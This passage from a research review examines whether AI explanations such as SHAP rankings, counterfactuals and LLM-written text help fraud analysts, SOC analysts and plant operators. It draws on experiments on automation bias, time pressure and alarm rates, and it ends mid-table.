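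The next table shows the results as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from having no explanation, and a higher value means more correct or more confident decisions. The odds ratios for clarity compare each explanation with the average explanation. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
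| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The feature's average | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values taken together from past cases (marginal) | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values taken separately from past cases (joint-marginal) | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar past cases (conditional) | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 | 1.23 |
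| Values from an altered case with a different verdict (counterfactual) | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from past cases with a chosen range of scores (filtered conditional) | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, as every interval for accuracy includes 1. Confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and average-value versions. If people call 40% of their decisions "strong" without an explanation, the largest effect, an odds ratio of 1.58, would raise that to about 51%.

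### How much the audit could have missed

The accuracy intervals are wide. If people decide correctly 70% of the time without an explanation, the interval for the zero version (0.71 to 1.52) corresponds to about 62% to 78% accuracy with one. A fraud team or a SOC would care about a change of eight points in either direction, so the audit does not show that explanations leave accuracy unchanged.

A large benefit common to all eight versions looks unlikely. Four estimates are above 1 and four are below, and their geometric mean is about 0.95. But all eight versions are compared with the same set of cases without explanations, so the comparisons are not independent tests.

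Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the explanations create a serious risk of automation bias, because people became more confident but no more accurate. That pattern is a warning sign, but the researchers don't report whether people accepted more of the model's wrong verdicts when they saw explanations. If people had been too unsure of good decisions, some of the added confidence would also have been justified.

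People made many more mistakes on cases where the model's score was further from the right answer (an odds ratio of 0.19 for a correct decision). This fits automation bias, where people follow the model even when it is wrong, but doesn't prove it, because those cases may have been hard for both people and the model.

Only 5 of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Many of the others knew a lot about machine learning, and two-thirds of all participants already knew about Shapley explanations, so unfamiliarity with the technology alone doesn't explain the extra confidence. But few participants knew much about the subject of the cases they judged. There was no clear difference in accuracy between the professional analysts and the others, though five people are too few for a reliable comparison.

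Five of the seven researchers list an affiliation with Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Feedzai would presumably have liked to find that explanations improve decisions, so its involvement doesn't obviously account for the result. Its staff also worked on both earlier fraud experiments described below, so the three studies are less independent than if separate teams had run them.

### Do quality scores predict what helps people?

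Earlier tests of faithfulness, stability and sparsity matter to a buyer only if better scores lead to better explanations for their users. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested, for each case, whether a better score on any of the standard measures went with a clearer explanation or a more confident decision, after allowing for case difficulty and the participant's experience. None of the measures was positively associated with either.

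The zero version did best on the deletion test, but participants found it the most confusing of the eight. The filtered conditional version gave the sparsest explanations, and participants rated it confusing too. Overall, sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence.

Sparsity may have had little chance to help because the screen showed only four features whichever version the software used, so a dense explanation with 50 small attributions would have looked as short as a sparse one. The result might differ in a product that displays every feature.

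The audit compared the quality scores with clarity and confidence, not with correct decisions. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the versions, so a measure that predicts it would have been hard to find. A measure that fails to predict confidence may still measure what it was designed to measure. For example, a faithful explanation of a bad model should make people less confident. Model maintainers still need faithful explanations to find defects, but a team choosing a display for analysts can't rely on faithfulness scores to predict how analysts will respond.

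### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones, and analysts decide the uncertain cases. The study used 1,300 of these uncertain transactions, chosen so that half were fraudulent.

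The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanations listed six features and came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees. The analysts' accuracy fell from 62% to 51% when they saw the score, then rose to between 57% and 60% when they also saw an explanation.

That improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as if it were. For SHAP, the gain was 8.7 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from about zero to 18. This was the most promising result in the three experiments, but a more realistic test did not reproduce it.

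Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and transactions that were new to them. They kept the real fraud rate of 15% and used 500 transactions in each condition. Analysts could also escalate a case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. In two further conditions, the explanations were fake. One kind listed features chosen at random from those available to the model, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

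The researchers also replaced accuracy as the main measure with the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. For a transaction worth v dollars, the costs of the two kinds of mistake are

fraud approved: 3v

legitimate purchase blocked: (0.5 + 0.1 × 3)v = 0.8v

The 0.5 is the estimated chance of losing the sale, and the 0.1 is the chance of losing the customer, whose future purchases are worth three times the present one. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase therefore costs $300, and blocking a legitimate one costs $80. The researchers divided the total cost by the present and future value of all the legitimate purchases.

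| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, second experiment | Revenue lost, second experiment | Fraud caught, second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 49.3% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 38.7% |
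| With random features | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant features | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 29.9% |

In the second experiment, the score alone raised accuracy and sped up decisions. Adding a real explanation didn't significantly change accuracy, revenue lost or the share of fraud caught. The analysts were also significantly slower with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone.

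### Why the changed design mattered

The fraud rate probably explains much of the conflict between the accuracy results. Analysts who are used to approving most purchases will miss a lot of fraud when half the cases are fraudulent. In the first experiment, they caught only 25% of the fraud when they saw the score. Their accuracy of 51% may be due more to the unusual mix of cases than to the score.

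At a fraud rate of 15%, accuracy is a poor measure. Someone who approved every purchase would catch no fraud but still be right 85% of the time, which is better than any condition in the table. In the second experiment, LIME gave the highest accuracy and also the greatest loss of revenue, although neither result differed significantly from that of the score alone.

The fake explanations listed random features to test whether the content of a list matters. Any list might make analysts pause and look again, so comparing SHAP with the score alone can't show whether SHAP's choice of features helps. Analysts lost 9.7% of revenue with SHAP and 9.0% with random features. The difference is not significant, so this comparison gives no evidence that SHAP's choice of features helped.

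The analysts rated the information in the fake lists as much poorer and were only about as confident as with the score alone, yet they made decisions of about the same quality. They were more confident with real explanations, saying they were sure of 27% of their decisions with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. The extra confidence didn't lead them to escalate significantly fewer cases.

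The second experiment is more realistic, but it can't rule out harm either. Only about 75 of the 500 transactions in each condition were fraudulent. The share of these that analysts caught was 11 percentage points lower with SHAP than with the score alone, with a margin of error of roughly 16 points.

The order of the conditions is another problem. All the analysts saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the fake lists. By the end they may have learned to ignore the lists. One analyst reported ignoring them, and getting faster, after finding that some explanations didn't make sense. Another carefully checked the explanations against the data. With only three analysts, such habits can affect the averages considerably.

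### Results from other tasks

The idea that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, rather than better at judging it, predates these experiments. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested 1,626 online workers, who judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered law-school admission questions. The AI was about as accurate as the workers, and workers who had its help did better than either alone. Adding explanations to a display of the AI's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy. On beer reviews, workers were 89% accurate when they saw the AI's confidence and 88% accurate when they also saw highlighted words. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made workers more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

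Recent meta-analyses also find little average benefit. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had an AI with explanations did better than people with no support, but only slightly better than people who had the AI without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still. Feature attributions, similar examples and suggested changes to the input did not differ significantly in their effects.

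An average can hide conditions in which explanations work. To look for such conditions, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They compared the performance of a person and an AI together with that of whichever was better alone. The combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations when people received explanations but no feedback on the right answers, and better by 0.30 when they received both.

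This pattern is plausible, because people can't learn which explanations to distrust if they never find out when the model was wrong. But the positive estimate has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none randomized it, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways.

The measure also doesn't isolate what explanations contribute. The workers in Bansal's study learned after every answer whether they had been right. Together, the workers and the AI did better than either did alone, but they did just as well without explanations.

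### The best case for explanations

Explanations should help most when the reader can see directly whether they make sense. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports on a study in which people examined 200 images of products for defects. Those with explanations did better than those who saw only the AI's output, and both groups took about 4.5 seconds an image. An image explanation can mark a suspicious spot, and an inspector can tell at a glance whether there is a scratch. Most features of network traffic don't allow such a quick check.

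Explanations can also help people catch a model's errors. In the book-review part of Bansal's tests, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, compared with showing only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers learned to rely on the AI less because most of its mistakes there were easy to recognise. This fits the direct effect Matschak and colleagues found, that explanations made people less likely to give up a correct answer.

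The same thing could happen in security when an analyst knows something that the model doesn't. If an explanation lists the source address first, an analyst may recognise it as the company's own vulnerability scanner and dismiss the alert. But the analyst has to be able to see that the model is wrong. Many features in fraud and network data give little sign of a mistake, because an unusual value can fit an attack and a harmless change in behaviour equally well.

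The fraud experiments were arguably an unusually hard test of explanations. The two with professional analysts used only transactions for which the model's prediction was uncertain. The analysts also had little time to get used to each method and received no feedback on their mistakes. They told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the lack of feedback was an important difference from their normal work, where they receive it regularly. These are good reasons to run a longer test, but they don't show whether explanations would do better in one.

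### From fraud review to security and plants

Fraud review resembles first-line triage. In both, analysts work through a queue of cases, each with a model's score and a table of features, and can close, escalate or act on each one. Real attacks are a minority, and missing one usually does more harm than a false alarm. The fraud-review results probably apply best to quick decisions about a single file or login.

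A fraud analyst can often judge a purchase from one screen, while a SOC analyst may need to connect events on several machines. Feedback is also worse in a SOC. Cardholders dispute fraudulent charges, so a retailer eventually learns about many of its mistakes, but nobody may ever report a missed intrusion. If Berger and colleagues are right about feedback, explanations are less likely to help in a SOC than in fraud review.

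Rare attacks also make a fair test difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of attacks caught, researchers would need nearly 400 real attacks in each condition. If 1% of alerts are real, they would need almost 40,000 alerts per condition. Using a sample with a higher proportion of attacks would reduce that number but could change how analysts judge each alert, as probably happened in the first fraud experiment.

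Plant control differs even more, because operators may go weeks without a serious anomaly and so have few chances to learn when an explanation is reliable. But they can order an inspection of a component named in the explanation, which makes their task closer to product inspection than to fraud review. The fraud and inspection results can't establish whether a ranking helps plant operators. A study in a training simulator could, because instructors know which fault they introduced and can compare the diagnoses of operators who see the ranking with those of operators who see only the alarm.

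## What changes under time pressure?

Under time pressure, people often rely more on an AI's advice, including when it is wrong, and have less time to read an explanation that might reveal the mistake. In one experiment, people accepted 41% of an AI's wrong or second-best suggestions without a timer and 59% with one. Asking people to decide before they see the advice reduces overreliance but takes longer. Most of the evidence comes from laypeople or medical staff, not from security analysts or plant operators.

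### Three separate delays

An explanation can arrive too late because the software is still computing it, the person hasn't had time to read it, or the data don't yet contain enough information.

Computing an explanation doesn't delay an analyst if the software finishes while the alert is still in the queue. If an alert waits five minutes, even a method that needs ten seconds is fast enough. An operator who responds as soon as an alarm sounds would have to wait those ten seconds for the explanation.

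Faster software can't shorten the time operators spend reading an explanation or the wait for data. Fung's combined ranking worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, which is too late for an operator who has to act within ten seconds. The display could update the ranking as new readings arrive, but the top component might then change after a field operator has set off to inspect it.

### A time budget for one shift

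Suppose an analyst has to clear 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each. (All figures here are illustrative.) An explanation that takes 20 seconds to read uses 28% of that time, or 2 hours 13 minutes a shift if the analyst reads one for every alert. If the explanations saved no time elsewhere, each alert would take 92 seconds and the analyst would finish only 313 of the 400.

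If a useful explanation saves 120 seconds, the explanations pay for themselves when

share of alerts where the explanation is useful × 120 > 20

which means more than one alert in six. The break-even point depends heavily on the reading time.

| Reading time | Total per shift | Must be useful for more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 33 minutes | 1 alert in 24 |
| 20 seconds | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1 alert in 6 |
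| 40 seconds | 4 hours 27 minutes | 1 alert in 3 |

At 20 seconds, the explanations have to save time on at least 67 of the 400 alerts. If 1% of alerts are real, at most four of those 67 are real attacks, so nearly all the savings have to come from dismissing false alerts faster. That will be hard for benign triggers, because a ranking can make them look more convincing.

The 120-second saving may also be an overestimate. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), based on researchers' work inside a SOC, reports that analysts repeatedly gathered evidence from several systems during triage. A ranking saves time only if it lets the analyst skip some of these searches. If the playbook requires all of them, knowing which to do first may save very little.

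### How long people look at an explanation

People may spend only a few seconds on an explanation even when nobody is hurrying them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked online participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, first on their own and then after seeing an AI's suggestion. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

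The time people took varied greatly with the format of the explanation, although all three formats presented the same kind of feature ranking. Compared with a suggestion that had no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long when colours in the data table marked the important features, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. The comparison is rough because the bar chart and text came in a later round of the study with a different AI. Still, it suggests that marking values in a table the analyst already reads may add less time than a separate chart.

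Participants also took 46% less time when the AI agreed with their first choice. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to test whether people were reading, and 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone who missed it. An analyst who has already decided that an alert is harmless might likewise skip the explanation if the model agrees, even if both are wrong.

### Experiments with a time limit

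In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 online participants spend 20 minutes solving logic puzzles in which they chose the best medicine for a sick alien. The AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, always with a short explanation. Half the groups saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle but could keep working after it reached zero.

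Some participants saw the advice immediately, and others had to answer first. Choosing the best medicine scored 1, the second-best 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Over-reliance is the share of wrong or second-best suggestions that people accepted.

| Help from the AI | Score without timer | Score with timer | Seconds without timer | Seconds with timer | Over-reliance without timer | Over-reliance with timer |
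| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown immediately | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Immediate AI advice helped more under time pressure, raising the average score by 0.23 with a timer and by 0.11 without one. Over-reliance on that advice also rose significantly, but the average score hardly fell, probably because people who followed the AI more often also accepted more of its good suggestions. A SOC with the same average accuracy could still be worse off if the extra mistakes were real attacks that analysts dismissed on the model's advice.

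Every suggestion came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations increased or reduced over-reliance. The explanations were also easy to check against the rules on the screen, while most network features can't be checked so easily.

An earlier experiment by the same team switched the timer on and off every five minutes for 159 people. Over-reliance on immediate advice did not increase significantly when the timer was on. But once people had worked with the timer, they kept up the faster pace after it disappeared. If analysts do the same, habits they form during a busy hour could persist after the workload drops.

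Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate and explanations. Half the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. The researchers measured reliance as

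|final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

where "first" is the person's own estimate from the earlier round. Someone who moves from 20% to 30% when the AI says 40% scores 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

The countdown did not make automation bias more frequent. In each condition, with and without the countdown, people who had correctly placed an image above or below a 25% threshold followed the AI to the wrong side in 19 of 280 assessments. Their final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to be sure of the difference. Over the whole study, the AI's estimates led people to correct 29 mistakes about the threshold and make 38 new ones, even though the average estimate became more accurate.

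Similar concerns arise in professional settings with simpler tasks, such as face matching. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants decided whether the faces matched, saw the verdict of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and decided again. The system improved accuracy most at the shortest time limit, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell at every time limit. The photographs disappeared before the verdict appeared, so participants could not check them again.

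An automated aid doesn't always offset the effect of time pressure. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure, mostly because people missed more target items. They were also slightly less accurate with an automated aid (86.3%) than without one (88.3%).

Findings are mixed on whether time pressure increases reliance on tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) describes the evidence that it does as "robust" and uses it to test a new measure of reliance on AI. But Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which people relied on automation less when time was critical, and Swaroop and colleagues cite another in which people usually relied less on the AI when they had less time to reconsider a first answer. The second result makes sense because someone who runs out of time at that stage can keep their own answer.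 The effect of a deadline may therefore depend on whether it reduces the time for the person's own analysis or the time for considering the advice.

### Missing tests with analysts and operators

None of these experiments tested security analysts or control-room operators. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) had 167 security analysts work through a queue of 25 e-mails, but it varied what they learned about the AI's verdicts, not how much time they had. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) outlines, as future work, a 40-participant study that would reproduce a high volume of alerts. Hurter's air traffic controllers had up to a minute to study each display, but the experiment didn't compare that limit with a longer one.

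A ten-minute experiment with a timer also wouldn't reproduce the habits analysts develop over months of working through long alert queues. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts facing a steady stream of unhelpful alerts skim by severity, rely too much on the tools' severity scores and suppress whole categories of alerts.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they can follow the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions, in *To Trust or to Think*. In one, people made a decision before seeing the AI's advice. In another, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

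The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time and gave explanations that the researchers meant to be comparable to SHAP's. When the AI was wrong, people chose its ingredient 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% when the advice and explanation appeared immediately. In those cases, people found the right ingredient 27% of the time with the forcing designs, 8% with immediate advice and 49% with no AI.

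The forcing designs didn't improve overall accuracy across the meals, presumably because people also rejected some good advice. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show that deciding first is better than clicking a button.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also rated them slightly lower for trust and preference, although those differences were not significant. Across the study, people who liked and trusted the AI more were worse at catching its mistakes. A SOC that chooses a display by asking analysts which they prefer could therefore choose one that makes errors harder to catch.

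Answering before seeing the advice slows people down mainly when they are in a hurry. In the puzzle experiment, it added 3 seconds without a timer and 14 seconds with one. At the timed speeds, a person would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with immediate advice and 22 when deciding first. The total scores would be about 22 and 17, so deciding first would produce a lower total despite slightly higher accuracy. Over 400 alerts, an extra 14 seconds each would add 1 hour 33 minutes, and a 30-second wait would add 3 hours 20 minutes. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) also suggests that the benefits of getting AI help late may shrink when time is short.

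Deciding first could still be worthwhile for a few alerts where a mistake would do serious harm. Swaroop and colleagues found some support for using it selectively. Under time pressure, it raised scores on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% among the half of participants who over-relied most, but didn't clearly help the other half. This analysis was exploratory, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the result.

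### How many alarms an operator can handle

Process plants have long had guidance on alarm rates. The main documents are publication 191 from EEMUA, an association of engineering equipment users, and the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. The fourth edition of publication 191, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), came out in November 2024. According to Chemical Engineering, all three documents set the highest manageable long-term average at 12 new alarms an hour for one operator. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation* gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood", which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

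The next table applies the 20-second reading time to these rates.

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | Time for each alarm | Share taken by the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper end of EEMUA's recommended range | 1 | 10 minutes | 3% |
| Highest manageable average | 2 | 5 minutes | 7% |
| Threshold for a flood | 10 | 1 minute | 33% |
| SOC shift with 400 alerts | about 8 | 72 seconds | 28% |

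Operators in a well-managed control room have time for explanations on an ordinary day, but not during an alarm flood, when finding the cause is most urgent. Because one fault can set off many alarms, a single explanation for the whole group would make more sense than a separate one for each alarm.

Some plants start with an unmanageable alarm rate. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) examined 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. About a third met EEMUA's recommended rate of less than one alarm in ten minutes, and about another quarter had one or two in that time. These figures are old, but the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting the EEMUA recommendations may mean cutting alarms to around a tenth of their existing number.

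Adding an explanation to an existing alarm gives operators more to read, while a new anomaly detector also adds alarms. If a console already has 12 alarms an hour, one more from the detector puts it over the limit. IChemE defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act. A message that a group of readings looks unusual, followed by a ranking, may not meet that definition. Plants could show such messages on a separate, silent display, as long as someone is assigned to check it.

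### When to show an explanation

Several changes could reduce the burden, but researchers have tested them to very different degrees.

| Change | Delay it reduces | Tests so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show fewer features | Reading | Non-experts reviewing intrusion alerts |
| Open explanations on demand | Reading | Laypeople, and logs from one security team |
| Show them only for uncertain or costly cases | Reading | Related designs with laypeople |
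| Compute them in advance | Computing | Software timings |
| Keep them for later review | All three during the alarm | Rankings computed from recorded plant attacks |

Showing fewer features is the simplest option. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested this with non-experts, comparing a display of only the features its software selected as most relevant to an intrusion alert with a display of all of them. Tests with SOC analysts were left for later work. A short list may omit the feature that would have exposed a mistake.

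Organising an explanation better can also save time without removing anything important. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of AI recommendations on very small screens, every kind of explanation delayed people's choices, but structured explanations added less than half the delay of unstructured ones, with no significant loss of understanding. Adapting when to show the structured explanation also caused less delay than unstructured text, but it did not appear to be faster than showing the structured explanation every time.

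Putting explanations behind a button takes almost no time when people don't need them. In the meal experiment, the button worked about as well as the other forcing designs. In the Sandia deployment, however, analysts seldom opened the explanations, so a button may save reading time mainly because few people press it.

Explaining only uncertain or high-stakes cases could fit the available time better. If software selected 60 of the 400 alerts, reading those explanations would take 20 minutes. If 20 of them saved two minutes each, the analyst would save 40 minutes, for a net gain of 20. But the selection would miss cases where the model was confidently wrong. Explanations also didn't reliably help the professional fraud analysts, who reviewed only uncertain transactions.

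Swaroop and colleagues found that, without a timer, people over-relied on immediate advice more when it appeared for only some puzzles than when it appeared for all of them. They didn't find this difference under time pressure. The experiment varied the advice and explanation together, so hiding only the explanation might not have the same effect.

If the software computes explanations in advance, analysts don't have to wait for them, but they still have to read them. Computing in advance also uses computing power on alerts that nobody opens. For a plant alarm, the software can't compute the explanation until the relevant readings exist.

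Keeping explanations for later review avoids all three delays during the emergency. It also lets an engineer try several time windows, as Fung's team recommends. Plant staff should save the alert's inputs, the background data and the model version along with the ranking. Without this record, an explanation computed after the model is retrained may describe the new model rather than the one that raised the alarm.

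## Would another kind of explanation serve operators better?

Other kinds of explanation could suit some decisions better than a feature ranking, but there is little evidence that any of them improves analysts' or operators' decisions. One study with a mock security dashboard found large differences between four explanation styles, but it did not compare them with a feature ranking or with no explanation. Language models can turn rankings into readable text, though small models often reverse the meaning of a score, which the best models seldom do. For some tasks, a team could instead use a model simple enough to read directly, which would need no separate explanation.

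### One login alert explained in five ways

The earlier login alert scored 0.90 because of a run of failed attempts, a new country and a night-time login. The table shows what an analyst might see instead of a feature ranking if the model's alert threshold is 0.50. The past cases in it are also invented.

| Explanation | What the analyst sees | Decision it supports | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
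| Counterfactual | From the user's usual country, this login would score 0.40 and raise no alert | Which fact to check first | The change clears the alert, not the suspicion |
| If-then rule | Failed attempts plus a new country always raise an alert | Whether to change the model or add an exception | "Always" refers to the model's verdict, not to real attacks |
| Similar past cases | Of the ten most similar logins, eight were employees travelling and two were intruders | How much effort to spend | Past verdicts may be wrong |
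| Confidence estimate | 90% likely to be malicious | Which alert to open first | The figure may hold only for the training data |
| Plain-language account | Several attempts failed before this user logged in from a new country at night | What to tell a colleague or customer | Fluent text can include unsupported claims |

A counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that would change the verdict. To find it, the software searches for an altered input x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) while keeping f(x′) below 0.50. As shown earlier, resetting either the country or the failed attempts would clear this alert. Which change is smaller depends on how the software measures distance, and an analyst who sees only one may not realise the other exists.

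Ndichu and colleagues consider counterfactuals particularly suited to SOCs because they suggest what to investigate. But an intruder could also avoid this alert by renting a server in the user's own country. In a plant, a counterfactual might be that the alarm would stop if the tank level read 500 millimetres. An operator who took that as an instruction to drain the tank could cause harm if the sensor was wrong.

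Anchors, a 2018 method from the inventors of LIME, looks for an if-then rule that fits the alert and nearly always leads to the same verdict. A rule's precision is the share of matching inputs that get that verdict, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that match. The software looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those above a chosen precision, such as 95%. "Failed attempts and a new country" has a precision of 100%, because the model scores such logins at 0.80 or 0.90 whatever the hour. "Failed attempts" alone would have much lower precision, because the score is only 0.40 when the country is familiar. Unlike the irreducible rules discussed earlier, which must hold for every possible input, an anchor allows exceptions, and the software estimates its precision from altered copies of the alert.

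Similar past cases can show how earlier alerts turned out, which is part of the context analysts ask for. However, if someone closed a real attack as harmless, that case will reassure the next analyst. The software will also return the ten nearest logins for a new kind of attack, even though none of them is a true precedent.

A confidence estimate needs the right base rate. Suppose developers trained the model on equal numbers of malicious and harmless logins, and its scores are accurate for that mix. A score of 0.90 then means the odds are 9 to 1 that a login is malicious. If only one login in 10,000 is malicious in practice, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, which is less than one in a thousand.

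### Four styles in a security dashboard

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four explanation styles on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant reviewed 16 simulated alerts, four per style, and classified each one as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. An AI made a recommendation for every alert. Two senior SOC analysts had determined the correct answers beforehand.

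One style showed a confidence bar, and another gave a written reason of two or three sentences. The counterfactual style added conditional statements and, for some alerts, sliders for trying other values. The hybrid style showed the confidence bar first and put the written reason behind a button.

| Measure | Confidence bar | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
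| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental load (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants were significantly more accurate with the counterfactual and hybrid explanations than with the other two styles, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the counterfactual and the hybrid. Counterfactuals were the most tiring. Participants read the written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

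The study can't show whether any of these styles improves on a plain alert or a feature ranking, because participants saw neither. Each percentage comes from only 96 decisions, so the 17-point gap between the confidence bar and the hybrid is about 16 decisions. Rajhans rotated the order of the styles but doesn't say whether the alerts were also rotated among them, so one style may have had easier alerts.

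The study's "trust calibration" questionnaire measures only how much people trust the system, so someone who trusted a bad system completely would score 100. Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI was right, so people may have become more accurate simply by following it more. The software recorded when people changed their minds, which could have settled this, but the paper doesn't separate changes towards the right answer from changes away from it.

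The styles also contained different information. One sample counterfactual included the fact that the source address was on a list of known threats, which a confidence bar can't show. That fact may have helped analysts more than the "what if" format did. Rajhans, who manages software engineers at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting design advice preliminary.

### From scores to sentences

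Written explanations increasingly come from language models. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, describe a typical process for detecting faults in a power system:

1. A neural network reads three currents and three voltages and predicts "normal" or "fault".
2. LIME and SHAP score the six features.
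3. Software collects the prediction, the top features, the direction of their effects, and measures of the explanation's fidelity and stability.
4. A fixed prompt asks a language model for about five bullet points that a non-technical reader can follow, including how the model makes decisions and any possible biases.
5. The language model writes the text.

The language model receives a summary of the scores, not the neural network itself, so anything it writes about biases that the summary doesn't reveal is a guess.

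Errors can enter before any writing starts. Nanduri and colleagues report a SHAP fidelity of 1.00 for the fault detector, using the formula

fidelity = 1 − MSE(f(x), φ₀ + Σφᵢ) / Var(f(x))

where MSE is the mean squared error and Var is the variance of the model's outputs. This only checks whether the attributions add up to the model's output. In the login example, exchanging the values for the failed attempts (0.483) and the night hour (0.033) would leave the total at 0.90 and the fidelity perfect, although the ranking would be wrong. On a second task, predicting buildings' energy use, fidelity was 0.998 but stability only 0.719, so small changes to the input noticeably altered the attributions.

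Nanduri and colleagues didn't test whether the generated text matched the scores. Their own description of one missed fault shows that prose can misstate them. They write that the contributions seemed to point to a fault, but five of the six were negative, and together they lowered the score from 0.445 to about zero, which means "normal".

### Context that becomes a false reason

Some systems that explain network alerts give the language model the traffic record instead of attributions. In *eX-NIDS*, Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 and Llama 3 that a detector had flagged a connection as malicious and asked them to explain why. In a second version of the prompt, they added definitions of the features, the names of the protocols, and the addresses' locations, reputations and previous connections. Two experts judged the explanations of 50 malicious connections.

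| Language model | Added context | All arguments correct | Features used correctly | No invented facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
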